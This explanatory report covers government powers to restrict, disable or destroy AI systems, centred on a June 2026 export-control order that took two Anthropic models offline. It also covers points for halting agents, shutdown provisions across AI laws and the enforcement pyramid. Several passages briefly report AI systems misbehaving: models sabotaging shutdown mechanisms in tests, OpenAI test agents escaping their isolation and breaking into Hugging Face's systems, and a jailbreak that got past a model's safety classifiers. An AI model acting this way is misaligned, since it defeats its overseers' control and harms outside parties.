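# Government powers to restrict access to, disable or destroy AI systems

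## What an order against an AI system can act on

Governments can limit who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, make its operator switch it off, or order its destruction. Few of the legal powers they use mention AI. Legislators wrote most of them to deal with exports, unsafe products, privacy breaches or botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and officials have since applied them to AI companies. Sometimes the state seizes or sabotages machines itself. Otherwise it issues orders to people or companies, and the effect of an order depends on what its recipient controls.

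An order against an AI system can cut off more access than it asks for. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An order can also leave in place the material that prompted the complaint. The same article discusses a 2014 case in which a Spanish citizen objected that Google still surfaced a twelve-year-old newspaper notice. The EU's Court of Justice held that search engines must, under certain conditions, drop such links from the results for a person's name. Google could remove the links, but the notice itself was on the newspaper's site, and the ruling did not require the newspaper to delete it.

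### Models, systems and copies

A model is the part of an AI system that training produces. In practice it is one or more files of numbers called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

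Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. An AI agent is such a system. It combines a model with a program that passes information to the model and carries out the actions it specifies, such as making a purchase or changing a file. In the European Commission's guidance, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, not as a separate legal category. Anyone drafting an order has to distinguish the model from the system, because many systems can share one model. Withdrawing a recruitment tool from the market, for example, does not affect the underlying model, which other firms' products may continue to use.

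With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the provider controls or rents, and users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or turn the whole service off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. SB 53 uses "deploy" for both, since its definition covers letting outsiders run a model, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. But as Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted, closed-weight ones, because nobody can recall open weights after their release. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can shut down its own service, but the copies downloaded to other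 people's machines keep working.

A copy is the same set of weights stored somewhere else, and it works just as the original does. A derivative model is a copy that someone has trained further (fine-tuned) or otherwise altered, so its weights differ from the original's. An order meant to cover copies and derivatives should name them, and even then it binds only the party it is addressed to. Perez notes that if a court orders one company to delete a file, other holders may keep theirs, and that if it orders training data destroyed, the resulting model may keep running. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down derivatives too, but only those under their control.

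### Six places to halt a running agent

Agents are harder to halt than chatbots because their parts sit on more machines and belong to more companies. Perez starts from how they work. When a user asks for an email, the model only produces a request to send it, and a program that holds the password to the email account does the sending. That program is ordinary software. Revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection works whatever the model produces, which is useful to know, given that some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests. The program and the model ordinarily run on servers that belong to different firms. Perez counts six places where someone could step in:

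- The model. Its provider can stop it from generating anything more. By then the program may already hold earlier instructions, and it can still carry them out.
- The interfaces to tools and services. The deployer, meaning the business that puts the agent to work, typically controls these. If it cuts off one tool, the program may retry, pick another tool or send the task through a different channel.
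- The server on which the agent's program runs. The deployer or its cloud company can shut this down. Someone can start the program again on another server, and the model remains available to everybody else who uses it.
- The servers on which the model runs. These are the model provider's, and the provider can make them refuse one customer's requests or everyone's. The program keeps running without answers, and any calls it has already made to outside tools stay in progress.
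- The processors. Control here lies with the chip maker or a regulator. Export controls govern who may acquire the chips and do not govern their operation afterwards. Researchers have proposed processors that work only while someone keeps renewing a licence, which would reverse the default, since a chip would stop unless somebody approved.
- The power supply. The utility or the data centre can cut it. That ends the computing on the spot, but it may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it leaves untouched whatever the agent has done on other people's systems.

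The list is not in shutdown order, and Perez acknowledges that it is incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test communicated through a shared store of software components, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. Cutting that channel would have been a seventh option.

Halting an agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. The law also covers these places unevenly. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none in force that addresses the servers, the processors or the electricity, and none that provides for a halt at several places at once. The survey covered only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it does not rule out a general emergency power that could fill the gap.

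### An invented example: the frying pans

Suppose that a kitchenware shop uses an AI agent to restock its shelves. The agent's program runs on a server that the shop rents from a cloud company, and it uses a hosted model that a different firm operates. One Monday morning, the agent misreads a sales report and starts buying far too many frying pans. By ten o'clock, it has paid one wholesaler for 400 pans, emailed a second asking it to ship 200 more if the price is under €9, and set up a weekly repeat order on a third wholesaler's website. It has also queued another purchase, which the program will submit at 10:15.

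An authority that wants to halt an AI agent could order the model provider to stop answering the agent's requests, or order the cloud company to shut down the server the agent runs on.

| What was in motion at 10:05 | Model provider stops answering | Cloud company shuts down the server |
|---|---|---|
| 400 pans, already paid for | The wholesaler ships them | The wholesaler ships them |
| Email to the second wholesaler | It may ship 200 more | It may ship 200 more |
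| Weekly repeat order | Runs again next Monday | Runs again next Monday |
| Purchase queued for 10:15 | Goes out, because the program already has the instruction | Does not go out, unless someone restarts the program elsewhere with a saved queue |
| Further purchases | None, unless the program can switch to another firm's model | None, until someone restarts the program |
| The model's other customers | Notice nothing | Notice nothing |

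The main difference is the 10:15 purchase. Cancelling the other pans means contacting all three wholesalers, and neither the model provider nor the cloud company has standing to do that, so the authority would need to address the shop as well. Shutting down the server could make the shop's job harder if the only record of the agent's orders was stored there.

### Power, duty and capacity

A public authority may have the power to order a halt to an AI system, and a company may have a duty to carry one out, sometimes on its own judgment without an order. Neither achieves much unless someone has built the technical capacity to halt the system. Laws often conflate the power, the duty and the capacity, or provide only one of them. Perez recorded the three separately and found a binding version of at least one in only seven of the forty instruments.

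Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems (for use in fields such as education or critical infrastructure) must build in a stop button or something similar. A deployer must suspend its use of such a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk. National market-surveillance authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, but no public authority can press the stop button. Neither the stop-button requirement nor the deployer's duty applies yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending regulation of July 2026, which the law firm Cooley describes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act is 2 December 2027.

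In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister may only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request may not have one.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies within its scope to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after defined types of incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Congress had not passed the bill by October 2026. The bill applies to companies that offer a system through a programmatic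 interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so a developer that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside it.

Some evidence suggests that the missing element is more often legal or institutional than technical. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126. For agentic systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5.

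These figures are rough. Two language models did the first round of coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Under their instructions, they also had to class harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. One of the two cited that instruction in 331 of the 506 cases, so a good deal of the legal majority is due to how Perez set up the exercise. The agentic result does not depend on that rule in the same way, but it is based on just 35 incidents, most of them involving vehicles and robots. If it holds, giving officials more authority over agents will not help much until someone builds the means to carry out their orders.

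### Where orders come from

A statute can impose a duty to stop directly, as the EU does with deployers, so no order is needed. More often, the statute authorises an agency to issue an order. These orders take effect without a judge's prior approval, and courts review them afterwards. An agency without that authority has to go to court first. Under US workplace-safety law, for example, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal district court for an order.

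Courts usually issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or to stop doing it. A party that disobeys can be penalized for contempt. Private claimants can also seek injunctions if they know about the harm and can afford to sue. Delay in getting an order matters more with software than with an industrial plant, because copies may spread before a claimant can obtain one.

Some halts begin or end in a negotiated settlement, which can leave outsiders with little information. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 restrictions after two and a half weeks of talks with Anthropic. Maldonado complains that the two sides settled through private letters and published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

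## How the powers are graded from mild to severe

Government measures against AI systems fall roughly into five steps, from an informal request to destruction. This scale is meant for analysis. It combines powers that belong to different agencies and countries, and no single law sets it out. The EU AI Act has its own sequence, which covers only part of the range.

| Step | What the authority does | What keeps running | How the measure ends |
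|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Asks a company to delay, limit or stop something | Whatever the company decides | The company or the authority changes its mind |
| Access restriction | Orders limits on who may use the system, or where | The system, for everyone else | The authority lifts the limits |
| Withdrawal from the market | Stops further supply of the system | Systems that customers already have | The authority allows supply again |
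| Disabling | Orders the operator to stop the system | Nothing at that operator, which keeps the weights | The operator restarts the system |
| Destruction | Orders the holder to delete the model | Copies that other people hold | It does not, unless the developer builds a new model |

The steps are ordered by how hard it is to get the system back. An official can lift an access restriction with a letter, but a company that has deleted its only copy of a large model has to pay to train another. Severity also depends on how many users are affected and for how long. Shutting a whole country out of a model for a year may do more harm than turning it off everywhere for an afternoon. It also matters who carries out the order. A company that switches off its own service can warn customers and save unfinished work first, whereas customers get no warning if police take the servers away.

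Some cases fit the scale badly. The June 2026 order to Anthropic formally restricted access but ended in a global shutdown. In a Tesla "recall" under US vehicle-safety law, owners kept their cars, which downloaded a software update. An order to delete a model is the most severe step, yet users may hardly notice it if other people have copies of the weights and keep running them. Because the steps describe what an order requires, anyone judging its severity has to look at its effect separately.

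### Why regulators are advised to start low

The usual advice on using such powers comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid narrows because a regulator should need each step less often than the one below it. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down when it does.

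One argument for starting with persuasion is that it takes little effort, and many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. Punishing those companies straight away wastes effort and gives them a reason to hide the next problem. Persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, also works better when the company knows that the regulator could use the harsher powers at the top. A regulator whose only power is to close a business is in a weak position, because everyone can see that it will almost never do so.

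Unlike the five-step scale, the pyramid includes fines and prosecutions, which can leave an AI system running, and is designed for a regulator that has all the powers in it. No US agency has all of those powers over AI. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, for example, but the best-known deletion orders have come from Federal Trade Commission cases.

Maldonado argues for starting with mild measures for AI too. The order to Anthropic followed reports of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Maldonado says the government should have disclosed the jailbreak to the company in confidence, allowed it a fixed period to repair the safeguards and check the repair, and escalated only if that failed. Even then, officials could have tried a measure short of a shutdown, such as limiting the most capable models to vetted users.

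Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The pyramid is poorly suited to such risks because the regulator has to see one step fail before trying the next, which takes time. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) argues, about regulation in general, that where a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. Braithwaite's later work allows for this by treating the low start as a presumption that an urgent danger can override.

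The OpenAI test of July 2026, in which supposedly isolated agents communicated, suggests how little time a regulator might have. Agents in that test also reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. During those four days a regulator would not have known which developer to persuade or shut down, so the case supports faster detection at least as much as harsher first steps.

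The objection is a good reason to give some authority an emergency power, such as the one in South Korea, but a weaker reason to routinely start with severe powers. Whether to start with them depends on how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could undo it, and most disputes between governments and AI companies so far have left time to talk first.

### Requests without legal force

A government can ask a company for something without a statute. In the United States, requests to AI developers grew out of voluntary testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perez recounts that by May 2026 the arrangement also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI.

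President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after weeks of infighting in the administration over how mandatory AI testing should be. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

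Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance (official approval before release) for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the order as barring such requirements, but the wording is narrower. The order does not create an approval requirement, and section 5 leaves intact any authority that agencies have under other laws.

That distinction mattered ten days later, when the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the executive order. They are compatible with its wording, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing now knew that the government had other means available.

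### The delay of GPT-5.6

The voluntary framework was not ready when OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most powerful. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. Mythos, one of the two Anthropic models, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

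OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). For the vetting, OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI publicly objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had also concluded that Sol's hacking ability was below the "Critical" threshold in the company's own safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

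The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The full release came on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. By the measures of severity above, this intervention was mild because it was short and easy to reverse, and the company carried it out itself, though it delayed access for almost all of OpenAI's customers.

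Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could really have refused. A White House official denied to Axios that the administration had cleared the model, adding that "no such permission is required or granted." But unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describe a call in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against a public release without approval from government agencies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the United States has had an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos.

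The Anthropic order gave OpenAI an obvious reason to cooperate, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The source who spoke to Axios about the request said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

A request is milder than an order, but it can be harder to challenge. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan point out that an informal system has no published criteria or appeal process, so officials could favour one company over another and leave the other company without legal recourse. The framework that followed did little to address this complaint. The White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish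 it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.) According to Perez's summary, each company should put controls in place and have an in-house team and an outside auditor. A committee of the company's board then examines the auditors' reports.

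Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The text allows for the steps to be put into legislation later, and the companies had already taken or promised some of them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. The accord now has a timetable, under which the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

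The accord has no provision for halting a model. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed could report this to the board committee, and the company would then decide what to do.

Companies sometimes hold back a model on their own initiative. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. Perez uses the episode to show how limited a voluntary halt can be.

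### How many AI rules include a power to stop

Perez's survey of forty instruments includes both the executive order and the accord, and neither contains a binding stop provision. The survey covers laws and other official documents written mainly to govern AI, issued by bodies ranging from single US states to international organizations, along with technical standards and corporate safety frameworks.

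Seven of the forty contain a binding power, duty or capacity to stop a system or service:

- the EU AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- China's measures on generative AI (2023) and on human-like interactive AI (2026);
- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and its newer Framework Act on AI; and
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others act on a service or its use, which can fall well short of shutting the system down. In California, for example, if a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system, but other licensees can keep using it.

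Some of this scarcity comes from how Perez compiled the list. Thirteen of the forty instruments are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding stop provision from under a fifth to a quarter. At least ten other entries are voluntary documents, such as the OECD's AI principles, which could not have bound anyone.

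Perez also left some real powers out of the count. These include general enforcement remedies and measures against a single user, such as suspending an account. Perez excluded a Chinese rule that makes app stores remove offending apps, and two earlier Chinese regulations with suspension powers, because each of those governs one particular application of AI. The count also excludes laws that ban an output, such as intimate deepfakes, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas transport code, which requires the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that is not in safe condition.

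For the same reason, the survey does not cover export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. The survey is therefore good evidence that legislators seldom include powers to stop AI when they write rules for it, but it reveals little about how much a government can do under existing laws.

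## Barring foreign users: export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical information may go to foreigners. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an order imposing such controls on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public worldwide for nineteen days.

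### How a licence requirement comes about

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An item can be controlled without being banned from export. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

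Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer from India on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

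A new control normally starts as a published rule that the public can comment on. BIS can skip that step by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

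These rules had barely covered AI models before. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of certain models to the control list. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. That entry was the only listed control on model weights when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, but the letter did not rely on it.

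### The order and the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. According to Perez, the classifiers passed requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round these safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

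At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

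The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic called the order disproportionate in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

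Commerce did not publish the letter. Bloomberg did on 16 June, revealing that Lutnick had cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter gave no facts to support applying either provision. Two days later, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing explanation. They asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other developers' models could do the same things, and what would have to change before Commerce lifted the restriction.

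### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government made most of its case outside the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), recounts the version given by David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the jailbreak could yield a working cyber weapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness". In July, Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and added that such assessments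 were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

On 12 June, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks. It reported that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, but the company had not mentioned this code in its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could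 write the same demonstration.

Anthropic said it rated the jailbreak as minor because of how it had set Fable 5's classifiers. They blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still only reach harmless work. Anthropic believed the Amazon technique got no further than this safety margin. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, and no tester had found one for Fable 5.

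Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter. The outputs in the Amazon report seem unlikely to have been dangerous in themselves. Officials could still have had reason to worry about the next jailbreak, since only Anthropic's safeguards kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

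The two sides may not disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. The company replied that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is compatible with Sacks's account if officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model over a problem the company considered trivial.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this permission covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was released from the controls first, presumably because officials could vet its users one organisation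 at a time. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Around 100 vetted US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The vetted US institutions, with talks under way about adding others |

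By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate.

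Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

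- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack; and
- how easily someone could find out about it.

The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first, because weaker models could match the results. If Commerce and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have debated how the technique scored on it.

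The settlement left Commerce with considerable leverage. In the 30 June letter, Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if the situation changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no guarantees about the process. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it kept coordinating with the government over which other partners should have it.

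### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns text. The order can lawfully apply to that customer only if something in this exchange counts as the export of a controlled item. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because anyone with a copy can run the model without Anthropic. But the customer in Toronto never receives them. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, who might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Even the weights count as "technology" only if they are necessary to develop, produce or use some other item under Commerce's jurisdiction, and Mayer Brown observes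 that the letter does not identify one.

The outputs do reach the customer. Rozenshtein argues that if Fable 5 wrote attack code for someone abroad, that answer might be information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. This would make some answers controlled technology, but not all of them. A summary of a lease, for example, would not help anyone build a cyber weapon. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter restricts the models and does not mention particular outputs.

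The remaining reading, that access to the running model is itself the export, fits the order best but has the least support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology.

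Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can give away its abilities through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It would therefore be odd to treat the possibility of distillation as a release of the model.

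Congress has considered a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition could cover a foreign student in Ohio who uses a model on a server in Oregon.

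The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where another tracker, PolicySoup, still listed it in August (*Remote Access Security Act*). Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is modest evidence of this, since legislators also write bills to remove doubt, but it supports the same conclusion as the advisory opinions. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still need to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction.

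### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities gives this concern a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

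Lutnick also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read it, the same section requires. Kessler testified in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

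Sanctions are another possible legal route. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a category of its control list used for newly identified technologies. Developers would then at least know which technical thresholds concerned the government.

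Overall, Commerce had a respectable case for restricting access to the weights and a weak one for cutting off ordinary users. One of those users, Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The firm argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Anthropic had complied within hours. A company that faces criminal penalties and has about 90 minutes to decide will usually obey before contesting the order, so a legally doubtful order can still take a model offline for weeks.

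### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as available to hundreds of millions of people. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when it went offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the two models also weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. If the aim was to keep hackers from exploiting software flaws, taking a strong tool away from defenders worked against that aim.

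Many businesses use AI models through an API, and some of their software switches to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to find every internal tool that could send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A company could have compliance problems even if no one there knowingly used either model. Commerce gave these customers no notice when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

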